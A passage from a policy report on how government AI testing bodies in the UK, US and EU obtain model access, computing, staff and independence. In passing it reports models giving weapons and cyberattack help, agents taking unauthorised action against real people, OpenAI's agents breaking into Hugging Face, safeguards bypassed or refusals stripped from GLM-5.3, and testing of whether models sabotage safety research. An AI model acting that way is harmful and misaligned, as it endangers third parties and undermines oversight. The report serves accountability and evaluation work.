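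The letter is a good example of what a testing body can achieve without power over developers. The government could not order Anthropic to change Mythos, but it could tell British businesses what the model could do so that they could improve their defences. This required the test to be early, competent and public, and it did not matter much that UK AISI had no say in the release.

UK AISI has also found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its testers have got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Later in 2026, the institute reported on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, a later version of the model. The institute can evidently detect some problems in a model's behaviour as well as measure its knowledge.

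The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers are not told how developers train their top models. This hardly affects the institute's most alarming results, because a model that produces a working weapons recipe or takes over a simulated network is dangerous whatever its training data contained.

The missing information matters more when test results suggest a model is safe than when they suggest it is dangerous. A model may consistently refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it on questions very similar to the testers', in which case it might fail on unfamiliar ones. A low score on dangerous biology tasks is also hard to interpret if the testers do not know whether the developer filtered the training data. UK AISI is therefore much better placed to warn the public about a model than to reassure people that it is safe.

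### Who sees the results

The developer normally hears about problems and decides what to do about them. When the US institute signed the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST's 2026 announcement similarly refers to "voluntary product improvements". This feedback can make a model safer. It is also one reason companies accept testing, since skilled attackers work on their product before criminals do.

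In the United States, other agencies also see test results through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI nevertheless published some assessments until June 2026, when administration officials told it to stop. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction was to apply while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. According to the same report, White House officials had also told CAISI to remove its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft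 and xAI. The announcement's text survives in an email bulletin that NIST sent at the time.

CAISI continued to evaluate models internally after the removal. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research, three months after members of Congress began asking why.

The developers do not appear to have wanted this. OpenAI had discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power, and had publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The company may value competent testing, and it may also prefer a civilian body it has a long relationship with to security officials who might delay a release. A government can weaken its own testing body even when the companies want to keep it strong.

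UK AISI publishes more, but it too keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. This is often justified, because a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixes the flaw. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the institute is lenient with the companies that give it access.

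### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, led to the halt in publication (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave a group of agencies, led by the Treasury and the departments responsible for defence and homeland security, 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

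A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which may include companies that run critical infrastructure. The period ends with the first limited release, so the government may see a model well over 30 days before the general public does, though press reports tend to describe the period as 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum period of access.

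The time limit was negotiated. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a May draft that Trump had rejected. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Trump called off the original signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

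Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this part of it to require licensing or approval for new models. This part also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that was unremarkable at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

The Congressional Research Service says the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. If so, the order could give US testers some of the information that UK AISI lacks, although companies can leave if they object to the questions.

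In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres do not depend on money from developers because their contracts restrict outside work. A second opinion seems worth the added time and cost.

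The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that draws on Axios. They apparently did not see the final version until later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta still had no details on the day of the August White House briefing.

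Governments normally consult the companies they want to test, which know things about their models that officials need to hear. But when both the draft and the final version of the framework are secret, outsiders cannot see what the companies asked for or whether they got it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive".

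### When access was withheld

This secrecy makes it hard to know how often developers refuse a test in the United States. A company could decline to take part, or offer a few days instead of 30, and outsiders might never learn of it. The best-documented case of a developer withholding a model comes from the United Kingdom.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved organisations. It gave the model to US testers but not to UK AISI. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. In June a minister had told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). De Zoete told MPs that, according to Anthropic, no organisation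 outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

A partial explanation emerged later in September, when news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying a Politico report, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the administration wanted to ensure American systems were secure before its partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

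The request may not have been why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, since the company had limited the model to US organisations anyway. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. This is consistent with the official's account if American testers saw the model first, which is possible given that OpenAI had submitted it to the US review.

The British government could do little in response. Its officials played down the effect, and its public statements stressed that UK AISI still worked closely with both companies and with Washington. In private, according to the Financial Times, officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. The institute had more money and staff than any of its counterparts, but it still could not get a model that a foreign company would not share. If the four-month doubling estimate is roughly right, its results for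 earlier versions would soon have been a poor guide to the new one.

The US government is in a much stronger position, because the leading developers are American companies and it can restrict their exports. In June 2026 it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and Anthropic suspended Mythos and Fable for all users. ITPro reports that, to end the restrictions, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access. The testing agreements are formally voluntary, but a developer that has faced such restrictions may not feel entirely free to refuse the next request.

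*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration reversed its request about UK AISI in October. American developers may once again give the institute new models before release, but they are not obliged to, and the US government could change its position again.

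## Computing power and testing tools

Even after a developer agrees to a government test, the developer or a cloud company that hosts its model has to run the model if the weights are private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre queries OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. A government with its own supercomputer would have to do the same, and would still need the company to keep the service running and let the testers send enough queries.

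Testers normally supply the rest of the set-up, such as the simulated network that a model attacks in a hacking test, and they have to keep it secure. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which UK AISI gave models internet access, with the developers' filters for hacking requests switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute found no resulting harm but paused its riskiest cyber tests and disabled internet access for tests of this kind.

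### How a usage limit can change the result

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies charge by the token. A model working through a long task uses many tokens because it usually has to process the record of its earlier steps again at each new step. If it reaches the token limit before it finishes, the testers record a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with a higher limit.

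UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much test results depend on computing power. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure rose to about 14 hours. No model completed the institute's simulated 32-step network attack until the testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens.

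UK AISI found that every doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five percentage points, adding another five takes 20 million more.

A developer could therefore make its model look less capable by capping the testers' usage. It is not publicly known whether any developer has done so, but hosting arrangements have limited at least one government test. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber evaluations. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

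Even so, the two institutes found that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out, which would allow either institute to run the model itself.

### Testing without the developer's consent

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models are the best evidence of what a public body can do without asking a developer. In the first, in September 2025, CAISI ran the weights of several DeepSeek models itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to derail them. CAISI later ran a test that a Chinese developer would probably not have invited, and found that Moonshot's Kimi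 K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the results. It ran the model on cloud-based chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. The model roughly matched American models released two months earlier by DeepSeek's figures, but was about eight months behind by CAISI's.

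DeepSeek V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by much more on a test that DeepSeek could not have seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench may be harder, but the result is a good reason for governments to write some of their own tests and keep them secret.

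Anyone can download the same open-weight model, so governments can also check each other's work. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in a report dated 22 days after Z.ai released the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion on short hacking tasks, but found that GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5 on a simulated network attack. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of the next version, GLM-5.3. It found the model more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

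Companies can also test their competitors' models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but a government can check their results itself.

In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, but CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and one on GLM-5.3 in September. Apparently, either the instruction did not cover Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them.

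These evaluations still depended partly on American developers, even though the Chinese models had open weights. To conclude that a Chinese model is eight months behind the American models, CAISI also has to test the American ones, which it accesses through cloud services. For some of the GLM-5.2 comparisons, it used versions of closed models with certain safeguards disabled, and getting such versions normally requires the developer's cooperation.

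CAISI also did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, although the open weights allowed this. Crosley, summarising Anthropic's research, reports that a team with no experience of removing refusals removed them from GLM-5.3 with about $4,400 of computing. Many attackers could afford that, so CAISI's results may understate the danger.

### Public computing resources

A government that wants to run open-weight models needs suitable computers. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that in early 2026 NIST began looking for companies that could host newly released models for CAISI at short notice without retaining its data. CAISI would then depend on a hosting company instead of the model's developer. This dependence is milder because several companies can do the work, although some large cloud providers, such as Microsoft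 and Google, also train their own models.

The UK has more public computing to draw on. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it has priority access to the AI Research Resource and the country's exascale supercomputing programme. These are worth more than £1.5 billion, about 23 times the institute's annual budget of £66 million, so it could not have bought anything similar itself. But they are shared national facilities, and the institute's actual share of the computing time may be small.

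CAISI's $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund is for creating evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, issuing guidance and doing technical research, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The announcement does not give a separate amount for computing.

The United States and the EU have public computing programmes for researchers. The main American one is the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and relies partly on computing and model credits donated by companies. The EU and its partner countries run supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Both programmes could help public bodies study open-weight models.

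### What a long test costs

Each attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack can use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85 at advertised prices.

This is well below the model's list prices, which Crosley gives as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Most of the tokens in a long run are probably repeated input, which companies charge much less for. In CAISI's price list for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, repeated input costs a tenth as much as new input.

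Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April, has list prices five times those of Opus. If it used the same mix of tokens as Opus, a full run would cost about $425. UK AISI gave it ten attempts, three of which succeeded, so the test would have cost about $4,250 at most. One widely shared estimate was $125,000, but as Crosley points out, that figure applied the output price to every token.

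| Model | One run of 100 million tokens | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $12 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $460 |
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | $850 |
| Mythos Preview (estimate) | $425 | $4,250 |

Even CAISI could easily afford this. If it had no other expenses, its regular $10 million appropriation would pay for more than 2,000 tests at the Mythos Preview price. But longer tasks cost much more. UK AISI expects tasks that would take a human a week to require billions of tokens. At the same price per token, ten attempts of 5 billion tokens each would cost about $212,500.

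Time may be a bigger constraint than money. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, reports that UK AISI's best Opus 4.6 run took about 10 hours. Ten such runs would take more than four days in sequence, and running them all at once would require the service to process about 1.7 million tokens a minute. If testers have only a few days with an unreleased model, the developer's rate limit may determine how many attempts they get.

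It is unclear who pays for government tests of closed models. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report explains how the centre accessed the models but not whether it paid. The figures in UK AISI's report are advertised prices, which may differ from what it paid. Developers may give either body free credits or a discount, but neither report mentions any.

Free credits save a government little money. The greater concern is that they might run out. If a model is still improving when testers reach their token limit, those who can buy more tokens can continue, but those who rely on donated credits have to ask the developer for more.

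### Testing software

Governments depend less on developers for the software that runs tests. UK AISI built Inspect, an open-source program that gives models tasks and tools and scores the results. CAISI has used Inspect to evaluate Chinese models and has adapted ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to run on it. A smaller testing body can therefore start with software that another government has already built and tested.

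Some of the tests come from AI companies. OpenAI developed SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience (a set of difficult science problems), two of the benchmarks CAISI used to evaluate GLM-5.2. A company that writes a test knows exactly what earns a high score, so it may be able to prepare its own models more easily. CAISI reduces this risk by combining company tests with tests from universities and its own staff.

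Companies can also write tests with a government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale AI, which also sells data to AI developers, worked on it with CAISI and tried it on about 30 frontier models. The models answered most of the questions even when they recognised that the information could be misused. Scale has kept the questions private so developers cannot train models on them. This makes the results more reliable, but outsiders have to trust Scale and CAISI about the quality of the questions.

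Developers also release testing software. Anthropic created Petri, in which one AI model plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour from another, and a third model grades the conversation. Anyone can inspect Petri's code and change its instructions, so it matters fairly little that a developer wrote it. The choice of testing and grading models matters more.

### When AI models do the testing

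A large evaluation can produce more text than people have time to read, so testers often use models to grade the answers. CAISI did this when it measured whether GLM-5.2 complied with harmful requests, but its report does not name the grading models.

A grader from the same developer as the model under test may share its blind spots. If Claude fails to recognise a kind of dangerous answer, for example, a Claude grader may miss it too. The developer can also update or withdraw a closed grader, which makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Unless the grader runs on the government's own machines, secret test questions may pass through a company's servers.

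Safeguards on closed models can also hinder investigations. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the models' safeguards blocked some of this work because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A government investigating a similar incident might need a developer to lift the safeguards before it can start.

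Open-weight models avoid several of these problems, because a testing body can run them privately and keep the same version for as long as it wants. But they are less capable. UK AISI estimates that the best ones are 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking, so they may miss flaws that a newer closed model would find.

Another option is to use models from several developers. UK AISI tried this when it looked for security flaws in its own systems. The models had different strengths, and each found something worth fixing. Using several models reduces the chance that one developer's blind spot will decide the result, but it doesn't help with weaknesses they all share, so people still need to check a sample of the results.

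More worryingly, a model might deliberately do the work badly. UK AISI worked with Anthropic to test whether unreleased versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, including research on the behaviour of future models. The institute had to get these models from Anthropic before it could test whether to trust them as research assistants.

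## The pay gap

Even when AI models do part of the testing, people have to design the tests and check the results. Developers pay these people several times what a government normally can.

### What each side pays

UK AISI pays its technical staff a civil-service salary plus a technical allowance, which takes them well above the usual government rate. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, offered between £65,000 and £145,000 for people to attack models' safeguards. At the top level, the allowance is almost half of the total. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level. According to The New York Times, only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000.

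UK AISI pays well by British public-sector standards. In 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £70,179 to £85,000 for a two-year post that required security vetting. Even a senior central government post overseeing the use of AI across departments, at up to £163,000, may pay only slightly more than UK AISI's ceiling (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, 2026).

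The General Schedule, the pay scale for most American civil servants below executive level, stopped at $195,200 in 2025. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, explains how agencies can pay more. They can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). But salary and bonuses together cannot normally exceed $250,600, so someone earning $195,200 would reach the limit with a bonus of about 28%. OPM can raise the limit for particular jobs through "critical position pay", and the Pentagon can pay a small number of experts outside the normal range.

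The EU AI Office hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents, who are temporary staff paid on fixed grades that apply across the EU institutions. It therefore has little room to offer a sought-after engineer higher pay.

AI companies pay much more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs who join them frequently receive twice the federal pay cap in total compensation, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. The America First Policy Institute, citing the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi, puts median pay for the industry's software engineers above $500,000. The table applies the multiples to the 2025 cap and converts British pay at $1.33 to the pound.

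| Position | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, lowest advertised level | £65,000–£75,000 ($86,000–$100,000) |
| UK AISI, highest level below senior leadership | £145,000 ($193,000) |
| US General Schedule, ceiling | $195,200 |
| US General Schedule, ceiling with bonuses | $250,600 |
| New PhD at an AI company | about $390,000 |
| Median software engineer at an AI company | over $500,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | about $976,000 or more |

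The British and American government pay ceilings are almost the same. Someone with a new PhD can earn twice as much at an AI company as a government's most experienced testers do.

The most widely publicised figures are far higher, but they are a poor guide to ordinary pay. Meta reportedly offered up to $1.5 billion to recruits for its superintelligence group. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* divided the value of its employee stock awards by its 5,300 staff and got nearly $44 million each. Subtracting what employees must pay to exercise their stock options lowers this by only about $1 million. The average is misleading mainly because early employees probably hold a large part of the stock. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company had only about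 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its staff joined after that. Someone choosing between UK AISI and Anthropic today would be offered new stock at a much higher starting price.

### The cost of matching developers

Anthropic's filing for the listing gives a better basis for comparison. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that the company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $323,000 per employee for the quarter, or $1.29 million a year. Roughly $1.1 billion of this was stock. Without it, the average employee cost about $461,000 a year in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. These averages include sales and administrative staff, and researchers probably cost more.

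The $1.29 million also leaves out a large amount of stock. Anthropic grants employees restricted stock units, shares they receive after meeting certain conditions, usually including four years of service. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company had not counted these units as an expense by the end of June 2026. Anthropic expected to record $23.7 billion for them over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that would add very roughly $2.1 million per employee per year.

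The next table compares the cost of 100 technical staff at different rates with UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million. The last column shows how many people CAISI could employ at each rate with its whole $10 million appropriation.

| Rate | Cost per person per year | 100 staff as a share of UK AISI's budget | People CAISI could employ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US General Schedule ceiling, salary only | $195,200 | 22% | 51 |
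| UK AISI ceiling with pension | $222,000 | 25% | 45 |
| Anthropic average without stock | $461,000 | 53% | 21 |
| Anthropic average with stock | $1.29 million | 147% | 7 |
| Anthropic average with restricted stock units added | $3.4 million | 390% | 2 |

Employing 100 people at Anthropic's average cost per employee, including stock, would cost UK AISI about £97 million a year. That is £31 million more than its entire budget, which also has to pay for its other staff and for testing.

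CAISI could not employ 51 people at the General Schedule ceiling, because it also has to pay for benefits and computing. The America First Policy Institute estimates that CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time staff, and says that computing costs are why it has fewer staff relative to its budget than most agencies. Even the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI will need would pay for only 77 people at Anthropic's average cost per employee, including stock.

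A national government could afford £97 million a year, but it would struggle to justify to other civil servants paying each tester about £970,000, roughly six times the top of the Cabinet Office's salary range for its AI director. Developers could also respond by raising their own offers. Anthropic has plenty of room to do so, since personnel costs were only about 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

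### Other obstacles to hiring

Many people who would accept government pay take another job before the government can hire them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* says that US federal hiring typically takes months. Agencies can already skip many of the usual hiring procedures for technical AI jobs under direct-hire authority, which the Office of Personnel Management has approved until 2028. This makes it easier to choose a candidate but doesn't shorten the security check.

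MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reports a November 2026 speech by Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, which brings technologists into government. She disputes that pay alone keeps experienced people away and asks whether an agency could hire an interested candidate within two months. About 11,000 technologists have told her organisation they are interested in government work.

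Security clearance also limits who can apply. UK AISI's red team accepts applicants of any nationality, and its leader, Xander Davies, is American. Recruits need a basic security check, and the institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check. Some weapons work has stricter rules. The institute's *Research Scientist* advert for a job in chemical and biological risks requires eligibility for developed vetting, a high-level clearance largely restricted to UK nationals, which leaves a much smaller pool of candidates.

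In Washington and Brussels, citizenship rules are probably a bigger obstacle to hiring than pay. Most US civil-service jobs are open only to US citizens and nationals, while the America First Policy Institute says that most of AI developers' staff are foreign nationals. The EU normally requires its contract agents to be nationals of a member state, which rules out most British and American specialists.

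Developers' employees may also have to give up stock to join a government, because people who leave a company normally lose any stock they have not yet earned. Under a typical four-year award, someone who leaves after two years gives up half. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options had a paper value of about $98 billion, but employees could exercise only about $50 billion worth.

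The US government may then require new officials to sell much of what they have kept, so they miss any later rise in its value. The loss can be very large. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion seemed likely. Hogarth told The New York Times that the decision was "expensive" but right.

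Government jobs can also be insecure. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's summary of press reports, says that CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. A researcher thinking of leaving a well-paid job has good reason to wonder whether CAISI will still be doing the same work in a year.

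### Why people come anyway

Despite the pay gap, UK AISI has recruited people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Times reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and that some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". Davies joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

Pay is only part of what AI researchers want from a job. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* describes competition for researchers in Israel, where companies offer up to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options. Even there, researchers often choose an employer based on the problems they would work on, their colleagues and the available computing power. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts at drastically lower salaries because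 they want more freedom in their research.

UK AISI promises recruits influence over government policy, opportunities to publish, and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". It also advertises early access to several frontier models and plenty of computing power. Higher-paying employers usually cannot match the early access, because a researcher at one developer would rarely get to study its competitors' unreleased models.

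But the institute depends on the developers for that access. If they often withheld models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the institute would also find it harder to recruit.

Many people are interested in working for the US government too. OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to place 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first group and about 3,000 for its third. These numbers show that plenty of technologists will consider government pay, but not how many could test a frontier model, since both programmes cover technology jobs in general.

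### Vacancies and length of service

There are few unfilled vacancies to suggest that pay is too low. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, listed only eight openings, and at least four of those were just invitations to express interest. CAISI was not hiring for any of its teams, so higher salaries alone would not have added anyone.

UK AISI does not appear to publish figures on how long its staff stay or where they go afterwards. In one advert, listed on a jobs site as Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, the institute asks recruits to be available for at least 24 months. This suggests it expects many people to stay only a few years, but does not show how many leave sooner.

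Elsewhere in the US government, a research group at the tax authority said that in 2025 it lost 63 people who worked on AI. MeriTalk takes the figure from a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The losses are weak evidence that people leave because of pay, since the federal government made large job cuts that year.

### Whether higher pay would be enough

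Governments cannot match developers' pay on their present budgets, but UK AISI's red team has shown that they can still do useful testing.

UK AISI could afford a smaller increase. Giving 100 technical staff an extra £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million a year, or 22% of the institute's current budget, before pensions and payroll taxes. Someone at the top level would then earn £290,000, about as much as an AI company pays a new PhD. The raise probably wouldn't attract people who care mainly about money, but it could help those who want to join and have a mortgage or children to support.

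Raising pay in the United States would require changes to both the rules and the budget. Congress has let a few agencies, including the securities regulator, pay more than the ordinary federal scale. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a separate AI laboratory that would be government-funded but exempt from civil-service hiring rules. However, it compares the full-sized laboratory with the Software Engineering Institute, a similar research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, which must also cover computers and buildings, so a laboratory with a similar budget could not come close to matching developers' pay.

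Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", though he said this would still take more money. People sacrifice less for a short tour than for a career in government, and those who have just left a developer bring recent knowledge of how it trains and tests its models.

Short tours work well only if hiring is fast. If a post stays empty for six months after each two-year tour, it is vacant a fifth of the time. Cutting the delay to two months, as Anastasoff's test requires, would reduce the vacancy rate to about 8%. For a body with 100 such posts, that would be like gaining 12 staff without raising anyone's salary.

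New staff also need time to learn the work. If that takes four months, it uses up a third of a one-year term but only a sixth of a two-year one. UK AISI's request for at least 24 months therefore makes sense, even if it deters some people. A testing body needs some permanent staff as well, to train newcomers and keep its methods consistent, and it may have to pay them more to stay. A tester who plans to return to a developer after two years also has a reason not to upset a future employer.

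## Staff who move between companies and government

Governments that cannot match developers' pay can still hire former company employees, borrow current ones, or appoint part-time advisers who keep outside business interests. Officials also leave government to work for companies. Each kind of move creates a different reason to favour a company. A former employee may still own shares in the company, a borrowed employee expects to return to it, an adviser may have investments in several companies, and an official may want a job at one.

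### Hiring people who have left a developer

UK AISI's technical leaders came largely from developers and universities. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team until she left in 2023, Markson reports in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to AISI. In the United States, CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

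These people bring the contributory expertise that governments mostly lack, and having worked inside a developer, they know better what to ask for.

The most obvious conflict is financial, because a former employee may have kept shares that would fall in value after a damaging test result. Cultural capture is also a risk, since testers may trust former colleagues more than they should. Somebody who learned to test models at OpenAI may also have picked up OpenAI's ideas about which dangers matter, and selling their shares would not change those ideas.

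There is little sign so far that former employees have protected their old companies. UK AISI has reported gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, although its secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. CAISI does not appear to have disclosed what Christiano owns or whether he recuses himself from any cases. This is not evidence of a conflict, but outsiders have to trust that CAISI has dealt with any that exists.

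Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic when the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI in April 2026. He lost the job within days, and accounts differ on how. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into his tenure, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for the company.

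If a conflict of interest had been the problem, the department could have told Burns to sell any Anthropic shares and leave decisions about the company to somebody else. Ruling him out because he used to work there goes much further, and the administration does not seem to have minded his time at OpenAI. CAISI still has to test Anthropic's models, and a poor result is less convincing if the government has just removed CAISI's director for having worked at the company.

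### Borrowing people whom companies still employ

Someone on secondment from an AI company works temporarily for the government while the company still employs them. The government gets a person with up-to-date knowledge, often at little or no cost. But the secondee's next promotion depends on the company, so their conflict of interest is stronger than that of someone who has left the company.

There seems to be no public record of a developer seconding paid staff to UK AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office, though a short or informal arrangement might have escaped notice.

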